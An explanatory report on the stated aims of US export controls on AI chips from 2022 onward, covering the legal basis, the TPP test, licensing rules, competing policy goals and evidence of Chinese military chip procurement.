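# The stated aims of US AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2025

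## How US chip export controls work and what kinds of goal they can serve

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful computer chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make such chips. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Developers link thousands of these chips to train AI models, and also use them to run the trained models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. A weapons laboratory can use the same chips to simulate a missile's flight, so governments treat them as dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses.

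The restrictions took their present form in October 2022, with China as the main target. Between then and January 2025 an office of the US Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued four packages of rules:

- 7 October 2022 (announced): controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment, in a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022).
- 25 October 2023 (published): two revising rules, one on equipment and one on chips, the latter being the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
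- 2 December 2024 (in force): controls on more equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- 15 January 2025 (published): the AI Diffusion Rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the chip controls and added controls on some AI models themselves.

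Officials gave several reasons for these rules, some of which would justify blocking exports of a given chip permanently, and others only until a better chip comes out.

### The law behind the rules

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress gave that authority to the President, and the Secretary of Commerce exercises it on the President's behalf. The act is one of several export laws. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), a report for Congress, lists it alongside the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons.

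Congress listed the permitted grounds for refusing an export in the statement of policy that opens the 2018 Act. Officials may restrict goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security. They may also restrict goods to keep them from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or to military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies. The other grounds are preserving American "qualitative military superiority" and carrying out foreign policy, which expressly includes protecting human rights. In a separate paragraph, Congress declared that national security requires the country to keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing.

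Officials who want to withhold a chip and officials who want to allow its sale can both cite the goal of maintaining US leadership. Congress wrote that goal into law mainly to restrain controls. Leadership depends on American companies being competitive in world markets, so officials must keep checking that their controls do not damage that leadership. But the U.S. Code also directs the President to maintain US leadership and to protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers.

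Apart from the loosely worded foreign-policy ground, nothing in the statement makes another country's general level of technology a reason for controls. An official who wants to hold back China's whole AI industry has to justify this by pointing to China's army, weapons or police, or to American leadership. Congress also told officials to use controls only to the extent necessary, after considering the effect on the US economy, and said that controls work best when several countries adopt them together. The chip controls began as unilateral ones. BIS acknowledged this in October 2022, when it promised to replace them if an international export-control group adopted controls of its own.

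### From datasheet to licence application

Suppose that Nvidia wants to ship an A100, a GPU for data centres, from the United States to a cloud-computing company in Shanghai, and take the rules as they stood at the end of 2023. Nvidia first has to classify the chip. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, with a code and technical limits for each kind. AI chips come under code 3A090. The main limit for that code is a measure of speed that BIS named total processing performance (TPP) in 2023, after a company complained that the word "operations" in the earlier version had no consistent meaning in the industry. BIS defined it as follows:

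TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of such steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is where the 2 comes from. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. In practice, an exporter can take the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second and multiply it by the bit length.

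Nvidia (2021) lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the score is the same, since 624 × 8 = 4,992. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. On 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations, the A100's best figure is 19.5 trillion, for a score of 1,248, but BIS tells exporters to use the highest result. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion 16-bit operations a second for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS does not count this figure, which would double the score to 9,984.

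The A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the limit of 4,800. A further test, which divides TPP by chip area, covers some slower chips. Both tests apply to individual chips, so a buyer with enough permitted chips can still assemble a great deal of computing power.

Nvidia next checks where the chip is going and who will use it. The 2022 licence requirement for AI chips covered China. A year later BIS extended it to most members of three country groups, including the countries under a US arms embargo. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restored earlier licence requirements for those groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also covers data centres abroad that provide significant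 computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter also has to check the Entity List, on which BIS names organisations that face extra licence requirements, and find out whether the chip is going into a supercomputer.

The Shanghai sale needs a licence, so Nvidia applies to BIS. Under the current regulations, BIS asks for a purchase order and the total TPP of the goods, and it generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order. Officials from BIS and other agencies then review the application. In 2023 such applications faced a presumption of denial, which meant reviewers would refuse unless the applicant gave them a strong reason to approve. The same presumption applied if the buyer was a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company.

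A presumption of denial also deters companies from applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the presumption for some chips. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when each case is judged on its merits. Under that rule, reviewers judge exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter meets conditions on US supply, security and testing. The A100 is far below both limits. The presumption of denial still applies to chips at or above either limit, and to any chip exported to China from a third country.

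### Chips that never enter the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made largely in Taiwan, so they can be shipped to Shanghai without passing through the United States. A law that covered only goods leaving the United States would not apply to those shipments. BIS therefore uses foreign direct product rules, which extend US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment.

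A foreign-made chip can come under such a rule in two ways. It may be the direct product of American technology or software that BIS controls, or it may come from a factory where the plant itself, or a major piece of its equipment, is the product of American technology or software. The equipment test is very broad. In December 2024 BIS judged American tools to be so common in chip factories that any integrated circuit can be presumed to have been made with at least one of them. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, similarly said of the October 2022 rule that every high-end chip in the world had some connection to the United States, and that China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality.

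Each of these rules covers a particular combination of goods, destinations, users or uses, so American technology alone does not bring a chip under them. In October 2022 BIS wrote one rule for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, both aimed at China, and widened an existing rule to cover more goods going to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. A Taiwanese factory could therefore go on making A100s for a German customer, but needed an American licence to send the same chip to Shanghai. The rules work only as long as chip factories depend on American tools. A Chinese factory that did not use them could supply Chinese buyers without falling under any such rule, which is one reason BIS controls the tools as well as the chips.

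### Four kinds of goal

A refusal to sell the A100 to Shanghai could serve several different aims. An *end-use aim* is to prevent particular uses, such as nuclear weapons design, whatever the user's general level of technology. A *fixed-capability goal* is to keep a country below a set level of capability, however far the leading edge advances. A *frontier-relative goal* is to keep the country some distance behind the leading edge as it advances. This is a *fixed-lag goal* if officials specify the distance, such as two chip generations, and a *maximum-lead goal* if they instead seek the largest gap they can get. The capability in question can be that of chips, chip factories or AI models.

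A hypothetical case shows how much the limits on chip sales can differ under these goals. Suppose the best American chip scores 200 in year zero, 400 in year one, 800 in year two and 1,600 in year three. A rival country's own chips score 100, 150 and 200 in years one to three. With a fixed-capability goal, the US government might decide that the rival must not have any chip that scores 300 or more. With a fixed-lag goal of one year, it would let the rival buy the previous year's best American chip. With a maximum-lead goal, it would let the rival buy only chips no better than those it can already make.

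| Year | Best American chip | Rival's own best chip | Limit on sales: fixed-capability goal | Limit on sales: fixed-lag goal | Limit on sales: maximum-lead goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | below 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 150 | below 300 | 400 | 150 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 200 | below 300 | 800 | 200 |

Under the fixed-capability goal, the government would license a chip with a score of 250 in all three years. Under the fixed-lag goal, it would refuse that chip in year one and approve it from year two. Under the maximum-lead goal, it would refuse the chip every year. It would approve a chip with a score of 600 only under the fixed-lag goal, and only in year three. But in year one it would refuse the new chip, which scores 400, under all three goals, so a single rule at a single date is weak evidence of which goal the government has. To identify the goal, one has to see whether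 and how the government changes the limit after the frontier moves.

The end-use aim has no column because it does not by itself require a limit on speed. A government with only that aim would license the 1,600 chip to a hospital and refuse the 100 chip to a missile laboratory. To do so, it must be able to tell the hospital's order from the laboratory's. BIS argued in 2023 that this had become much harder in China because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between the military and civilian research and industry. If BIS is right, an end-use aim can lead to a speed limit for the whole country, and the resulting rule may be indistinguishable from one with a fixed-capability goal.

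The goals also call for different policies toward the rival's chip factories. Suppose the rival is on course to make a chip that scores 350 by year three. A government with the fixed-capability goal has to prevent that, probably by withholding chip-making machines well beforehand. A government with the one-year-lag goal can leave the factories alone, because by year three it is willing to sell the rival chips that score 800. A government with the maximum-lead goal withholds the machines from the first year, because any improvement at the rival's factories narrows the gap.

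The maximum-lead goal fits the 2018 Act least well. Congress allowed controls only to the extent necessary, and without a target lead it is hard to say when a control stops being necessary. The goal does have some support in the Act's aim of preserving "qualitative military superiority", since that means staying ahead of others and Congress did not say how far ahead.

### What counts as a stated aim

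An aim counts as stated when the government has put it on record in its own name, which excludes analysts' reconstructions and anonymous briefings. For any one rule, the preamble deserves the most weight. BIS prints this explanatory text with the rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The preamble is not binding, but BIS uses it to give its reasons for the rule's binding changes.

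A preamble has to be read carefully to see whose claims it contains, because BIS also uses it to respond to public comments. Some of the broader claims in the October 2023 preamble come from the 43 comments BIS received on the October 2022 rule. One commenter called the controls the best option for national security because they addressed military use, and BIS agreed. Another expected China to come under growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI, but BIS only acknowledged that comment.

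The wording of a preamble also matters legally. Under the U.S. Code, officials may use their export-control power "only in furtherance of" the objectives in the Act's policy statement. If BIS wrote that it wanted to shield American chip companies from Chinese competitors, it would come close to admitting that it had exceeded its authority. When a commenter complained that the 2022 rule ran counter to American support for free trade, BIS answered that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures". In December 2024, BIS justified its new controls on memory by quoting the Act on military potential and human rights and citing the section numbers.

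BIS would need such phrases whatever its main motive was, so they are weak evidence of which motive counted most. Details that the Act did not require BIS to include are better evidence, such as a named technology, a comparison with the United States, or an explanation of how a lack of chips would delay someone.

Preambles matter even more because BIS does not have to publish a proposal and invite comments before a rule takes effect, as it noted in its January 2026 rule. BIS skipped these steps in 2022, and explained a year later that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and obtain key equipment.

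Press releases are shorter than the rules they announce, and BIS writes them for journalists. They are good evidence of which reasons the government wanted people to hear, but weaker evidence of how the officials who wrote a rule understood its scope.

A speech by a senior official can state an aim for the whole policy without using the Act's vocabulary. It can also describe an ambition that no rule implements, so it is stronger evidence of the controls' aims once the agency has taken it up. BIS took up one such speech in 2023, after a commenter quoted National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on how large a lead the United States should seek. BIS described his remarks as an example of "the Administration previewing policy and related controls", and called its 2022 rule consistent with the policy he had set out.

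White House speeches should also be taken seriously because the power to control exports belongs to the President, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is not always the real author of the rules it issues. BIS stated in a November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's own security staff, had directed and written the rule on data centres abroad.

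## Denying computing power for weapons and surveillance: the October 2022 rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In about two pages of preamble, it argued that the chips make supercomputers and AI systems possible, that China uses both to design weapons, run its armed forces and watch its own citizens, and that restricting the chips would limit these uses. BIS applied the restrictions to the whole country because, it said, sellers cannot reliably tell a military buyer in China from a civilian one.

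### How chips help weapons designers and police

BIS wrote that China was using supercomputers, in which thousands of processors work on one problem, to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced missiles. Designers use these machines to replace some physical tests with calculation. A program divides the warhead, or the air around the missile, into small cells and calculates the pressure and temperature in each cell at short time steps. Halving the width of the cells produces eight times as many and usually requires time steps half as long, so the amount of calculation grows about sixteenfold. A laboratory without the faster chips can still do the calculation, but it has to use larger cells or wait longer. A shortage of chips should therefore slow weapons design and make it less accurate, without stopping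 it.

BIS also quoted an April 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. This helps explain the government's alarm, but it is a weaker explanation for restricting chips, because a country mainly needs nuclear material and factories to build more warheads of an existing design.

On AI, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It said China was also using it in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software identifies enemy signals and chooses how to disrupt them. BIS added that the Chinese authorities were tracking citizens with AI surveillance tools that process huge amounts of data. A police force needs chips both to train a model for such surveillance,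 for example to recognise faces, and to run it on video from many cameras.

BIS stated most of these uses as fact, without citing evidence for each. Later procurement records support its claims about military uses. *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published in 2023 and 2024. CSET found that the PLA was seeking AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, among other things. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles. These requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it can do.

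### The Tianhe machines and the 28 organisations

The most specific evidence in the preamble concerns the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university. BIS repeated a finding, first published in February 2015, that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, at national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The US government believed that China was using both machines in "nuclear explosive activities". BIS did not explain the grounds for that belief or describe the calculations in the 2022 preamble.

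NUDT and the three centres are among the 28 Chinese organisations for which BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made goods, because factories abroad make many of the supercomputer parts that are based on American technology. All 28 were already on the Entity List:

| Kind of organisation | Names |
|---|---|
| National supercomputing centres (7) | Changsha, Guangzhou, Jinan, Shenzhen, Tianjin, Wuxi, Zhengzhou |
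| Universities (4) | Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, National University of Defense Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University |
| Chip and computer developers (11) | Sugon, Higon, Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, Sunway Microelectronics, Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, New H3C Semiconductor Technologies, Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, the 772 Research Institute of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation |
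| AI and surveillance companies (6) | Dahua Technology, iFlytek, Intellifusion, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu |

BIS restated its reasons for listing 16 of the 28 entities. It had listed four for their part in supercomputers it linked to nuclear work. Five had military ties and were developing exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second. It had listed another seven for supporting the Chinese military, its modernisation or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. For the remaining twelve, which include all six AI and surveillance companies, BIS said only, in the preamble, that they raise the same national security and foreign policy concerns as the rest.

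### From named buyers to a whole country

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published days after the rule by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses the example of NUDT to explain why BIS extended its controls beyond the named organisations. In 2015 the US government barred Intel from selling the university its high-end Xeon processors. Intel's direct sales ended, but NUDT kept getting the banned processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them.

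The preamble's own explanation is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which BIS said "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". In 2022 BIS made this argument about Americans who help Chinese chip factories, and mentioned the policy only as background when it justified the limits on the chips themselves. A year later, in its reply to comments, it applied the argument directly to trade in general.

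There is good evidence that civilian organisations supply the PLA. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) found that research institutes and companies outside the traditional defence industry were active in military AI procurement. The sample was 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. CSET could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused this, but the cause hardly matters to an exporter, because a Chinese company ordering chips may be working for the military either way. For example, The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) reports that at least 23 of the Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organisations on the Entity List, although the records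 do not show Nvidia products in every deal.

BIS expected the country-wide licence requirement for chips and the computers containing them to produce 1,600 extra applications a year. It expected five from the separate controls on goods that the seller knows are going to a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory.

### What counts as a supercomputer

For those separate controls, BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and the double-precision threshold is a tenth of exascale (1,000 petaflops). The space is about 1,180 cubic metres, equal to a hall 65 feet by 64 feet with a ten-foot ceiling.

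A buyer would need about 5,130 A100 chips to build a supercomputer, because each chip can do 19.5 trillion double-precision calculations a second and the threshold for a supercomputer is 100,000 trillion.

BIS set the limit per volume, so the rule covered machines whose processors sit close together. This makes some technical sense, because processors running a simulation together have to exchange results after every time step, and distance slows the exchange. The volume limit also keeps a company's ordinary servers, spread over several buildings, from being counted together as a supercomputer.

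But the volume limit excludes large systems that are spread out. A data centre with 300 petaflops of double-precision capacity spread evenly over 166,400 cubic feet has three times the required capacity, but it falls outside the definition because any 41,600 cubic feet of it contains only 75 petaflops. The definition also doesn't account for how long a machine runs. A weapons laboratory with a 50-petaflop machine can run the same calculation as one with 100 petaflops in twice the time, provided the problem fits in the machine's memory. And because BIS counted only 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, a builder could assemble a lot of capacity for AI, which mostly uses shorter numbers, without reaching either threshold.

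### The original chip test

For individual chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security set two conditions in 2022, and a chip came under the new licence requirement for China only if it met both:

- Its speed multiplied by bit length, the measure that BIS redefined in 2023 as total processing performance, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting most working memory.

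The A100 only just exceeds the first limit, and Nvidia rates its links to other GPUs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have drawn the line just below a product already on sale. The preamble contains no calculation linking either number to a weapon. BIS asked for public comment on whether a broader or different control would be better.

The condition on data transfer fits both parts of BIS's argument, since simulations and AI training both depend on chips that exchange data quickly. CSIS read it as an attempt to target chips for the data centres that train and run large AI models, while leaving China free to buy powerful chips for single machines such as games consoles. Nvidia soon redesigned its chips to stay below the transfer limit, and BIS removed the condition in 2023.

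The speed condition fits AI much better than it fits weapons simulation. Physicists usually run such simulations on 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps, and the A100 scores only 1,248 on 64-bit numbers. A hypothetical simulation chip that performed 70 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and scored no higher at any other bit length, would score 70 × 64 = 4,480, which is below the limit. Yet it would run a 64-bit simulation up to 3.6 times as fast as the A100, which BIS restricted because of its speed on the shorter numbers that AI developers use. The supercomputer definition partly closes this gap, but only where the seller knows that the chip is going into a supercomputer.

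Both Tianhe machines were running by February 2015, so NUDT had built them with processors at least seven years older than the rule. If China did nuclear work with those processors, a weapons laboratory does not need a chip as powerful as the A100, and a limit at that level still allows the sale of plenty of hardware useful for that work.

BIS partly addressed this through the Entity List. Supplying the 28 organisations with any item covered by US export rules, including slower chips, required a licence, so the limit of 4,800 mattered only for other buyers. A government trying to prevent particular end uses could reasonably combine the two controls, refusing almost everything to known weapons laboratories and only the most useful chips to buyers it cannot identify. That would explain why there is a limit, but not why it was set at 4,800. BIS later described its approach as "calibrated" and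 said it had also tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with commercial trade.

### Whether weapons need advanced chips

One public commenter challenged the whole argument, citing research that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, so American controls would have limited effect on them. The commenter added that if the military needed better chips for AI-driven systems, China could probably make them, though more slowly and at considerable cost.

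In its October 2023 reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some Chinese weapons systems "may not rely on the most advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). But it called advanced chips critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that China uses to design and produce such weapons.

The second part of the reply is stronger, because a missile can carry an old, reliable chip even if its designers worked out its shape on a new supercomputer. A survey of the parts inside Chinese weapons therefore cannot show what the design laboratories need. BIS did not cite evidence that hypersonic missiles themselves depend on advanced chips. It also did not answer the commenter's prediction that China would eventually make its own advanced chips. By the preamble's logic, forcing China onto a slower and more expensive route would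 still be a partial success, but BIS did not say how much delay it hoped to gain.

The commenter's other premise, that the chips in Chinese weapons are made in China, is also open to dispute. CSIS wrote in 2022 that examinations of Chinese military equipment of all types had found it extremely reliant on American chips. If so, American controls would be more relevant to the weapons themselves, though controls on the most advanced chips might not be.

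### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The PLA publishes many of its tenders, so researchers can check whether it wants the chips that BIS restricted. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published earlier in 2022, covered 66,000 purchase records from 2020 of military units and state-owned defence companies. It identified 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of them designed by American companies. The PLA evidently preferred American chips, but the contracts covered very few. CSET also judged that controls on particular users would probably not be enough, partly because the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies that use American chips.

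The largest study since then is Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), written for the data company WireScreen. Costello examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that more than 540 of the records name a specific model of AI chip. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or the A800, a version that Nvidia made for China, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

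Some of the buyers match the preamble closely. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) lists units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks and plan war games. In January 2024, a military cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In one from May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, the successor to the A100, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling.

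A request for chips does not prove that they were delivered. Some of Costello's records show a supplier agreeing to deliver chips, but none documents their arrival. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of the requests they reviewed require Chinese technology instead.

Records from universities and research institutes come closer to showing actual purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by a research group in Washington, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that such institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Two of the 28 organisations from the October 2022 rule were still buying Nvidia products in 2026:

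- Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s, a newer and more powerful chip, in October 2026. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) adds that the chips were for its management school. Its cybersecurity school had rented servers with eight H200s each.
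- The supercomputing centre in Jinan awarded a contract worth about $22,000 in June for Nvidia graphics cards and small desktop AI computers, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The notice does not show whether the cards were the restricted version or one that Nvidia made for China.

Nvidia, which has lobbied for looser controls, dismisses the military purchases as trivial. Its spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". However, AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a commission of the US Congress found in its November 2026 annual report that Chinese AI chips still trail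 Nvidia's and that China is trying to evade the controls to get better ones.

Nvidia's comparison with 100,000-chip systems is reasonable if the worry is that the PLA will train a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general ability. It is less reasonable for the uses that BIS listed in 2022, because dozens of chips can be enough for useful military work. One of the university contracts that Reuters found called for at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

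This supports BIS's claim that the military has a use for the chips, but it also exposes a weakness in the country-wide limit, which can hardly keep a few dozen chips from a determined laboratory that can use shell companies and rented servers. The limit can still make chips harder to get. After the controls began, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, another of the 28, had to reissue some failed tenders, and Costello estimated that the PLA needed about a year to adapt.

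The same limit should affect buyers who need tens of thousands of chips much more, such as companies training large AI models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that this also serves a military purpose. China's leading commercial laboratories, rather than its government, develop the country's best models, and the PLA has sought to use several of them, including DeepSeek models trained on American-designed chips. If they are right, the US government can slow military AI by slowing civilian AI. Officials who accept this have a military reason to hold back China's entire AI industry, so the aim of preventing specific end uses no longer limits the controls much.

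### Where the preamble goes beyond weapons and surveillance

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence and surveillance. It also intended to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or further develop AI and supercomputers "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Read literally, this aim concerns what China uses the technology for. BIS did not say how far behind the United States China should remain, although National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had called for "as large of a lead as possible" three weeks earlier.

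The licensing policy only partly fits an end-use aim. For goods going into a supercomputer in China, BIS lifted the presumption of denial for certain users headquartered in the United States or a partner country, which makes sense if the concern is who operates the machine. It made no such exception for the newly restricted AI chips. CSIS pointed out that even an American company with a data centre in China could no longer buy them.

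Two passages in the preamble concern general capability. In one, BIS noted that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030". Leadership in AI would include medicine, translation and many other civilian fields, so an official worried only about weapons and surveillance had little need to mention it. But BIS may have meant it as a sign of how much China would invest, and a single clause is weak evidence. The second passage, in the part on chip-making tools, is clearer. BIS wrote that China's ability to produce advanced chips domestically would itself be contrary to American interests, without the qualifier "for uses" that it had included earlier.

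Those two words narrow the aim only if someone can tell the uses apart, which BIS thought was difficult. BIS gave no reason for wanting to hold back hospitals or search companies, but the limit applies to every buyer in China, so they lose access to the same chips as a missile laboratory.

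## Keeping "as large of a lead as possible": the aim announced in September 2022

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave a broader reason for withholding chips than the weapons and surveillance uses cited in the rule's preamble. He said the United States should be as far ahead as it can get in some technologies. Of the aims officials stated in 2022, this comes closest to a goal of maximizing the US lead.

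### The speech of 16 September

Sullivan (2022) announced the aim at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that works on technology and national security. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* divides technology policy into four parts: investing in research and industry, attracting skilled people, protecting America's technological advantages, and working with allies. It discusses export controls under the third part, in only a few sentences.

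Sullivan said that officials had to revisit the old premise of keeping "relative" advantages over competitors in certain key technologies. Under this "sliding scale" approach, the government had thought it enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead", which he said no longer suited the strategic environment. He said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips".

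Sullivan replaced the goal of keeping competitors a fixed distance behind with one that specifies no distance. The new aim was still relative to competitors, as any lead is, but it no longer included a point at which the lead would be large enough for the government to relax.

He used Russia as his example and did not name China in this passage, although he later described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". He said that controls the United States and its allies had imposed earlier that year had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be a "strategic asset" for harming adversaries and, over time, weakening them on the battlefield. This purpose differs from staying ahead, since a country can lead without making its rival worse off.

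A country can also extend its lead by improving faster, and much of the speech was about that. Sullivan praised the CHIPS Act, which Congress had passed that summer with $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. But the sentence about the lead came in his passage on export controls, so he evidently meant to slow competitors as well. In its October 2023 reply to comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also combined the two aims, writing that the most effective policy both restricts key technologies and promotes American and allied leadership.

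### A lead in chips, AI or military power

Taken literally, the sentence is about chips. Sullivan's only examples were logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, which store data. He mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech, grouping it with microelectronics and quantum computing in one of three families of technology that he expected to matter most in the coming decade. The other two were biotechnology and clean energy. He called leadership in all three a national security imperative, but he demanded the largest possible lead only in foundational technologies.

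The word "foundational" implies that the lead in chips is a means to something else. Sullivan said that progress in computing was leading to scientific discoveries, economic growth and military modernisation, and he did not rank these.

The choice matters because a lead in chips and a lead in AI can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best chips double in speed every two years, and China's best chips go from two years behind American ones to four, making them a quarter as fast. Suppose also that Chinese developers discover a training method, unknown in the United States, that needs only a quarter of the computing power. They could then match the best American model using the same number of chips. The American lead in AI would have disappeared even though its lead in chips had doubled. An official would need to know which lead Sullivan meant before calling this policy a success.

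Other officials were more specific. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, discussed the new limits on AI chips at a Brookings event on 30 September, transcribed in *Global China* (2022). He mentioned modelling, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and weapons development. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, gave a more military list a month later in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He spoke of sensors, radar, guided weapons and autonomous vehicles, and of AI that China uses to suppress its own population. Both men wanted the lead in chips largely for its military value, which fits the weapons rationale in the October rule. Only Chhabra's mention of language models points to a lead in AI more generally.

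### Computer limits that kept rising

Sullivan did not explain where the sliding scale came from. The old controls on high-performance computers are the clearest record of limits that moved with technology. The government measured the speed of these machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence for those above a certain limit. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials kept raising the limit.

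*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limits back to 1992. From 1996 the government put China in "Computer Tier 3", a group of countries it considered a potential security or proliferation concern, which had separate limits for civilian and military buyers.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in China (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers in China (MTOPS) |
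|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 (6,500 from January 2000) |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year on average. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. If officials had kept that limit, exporters would have needed licences for home computers.

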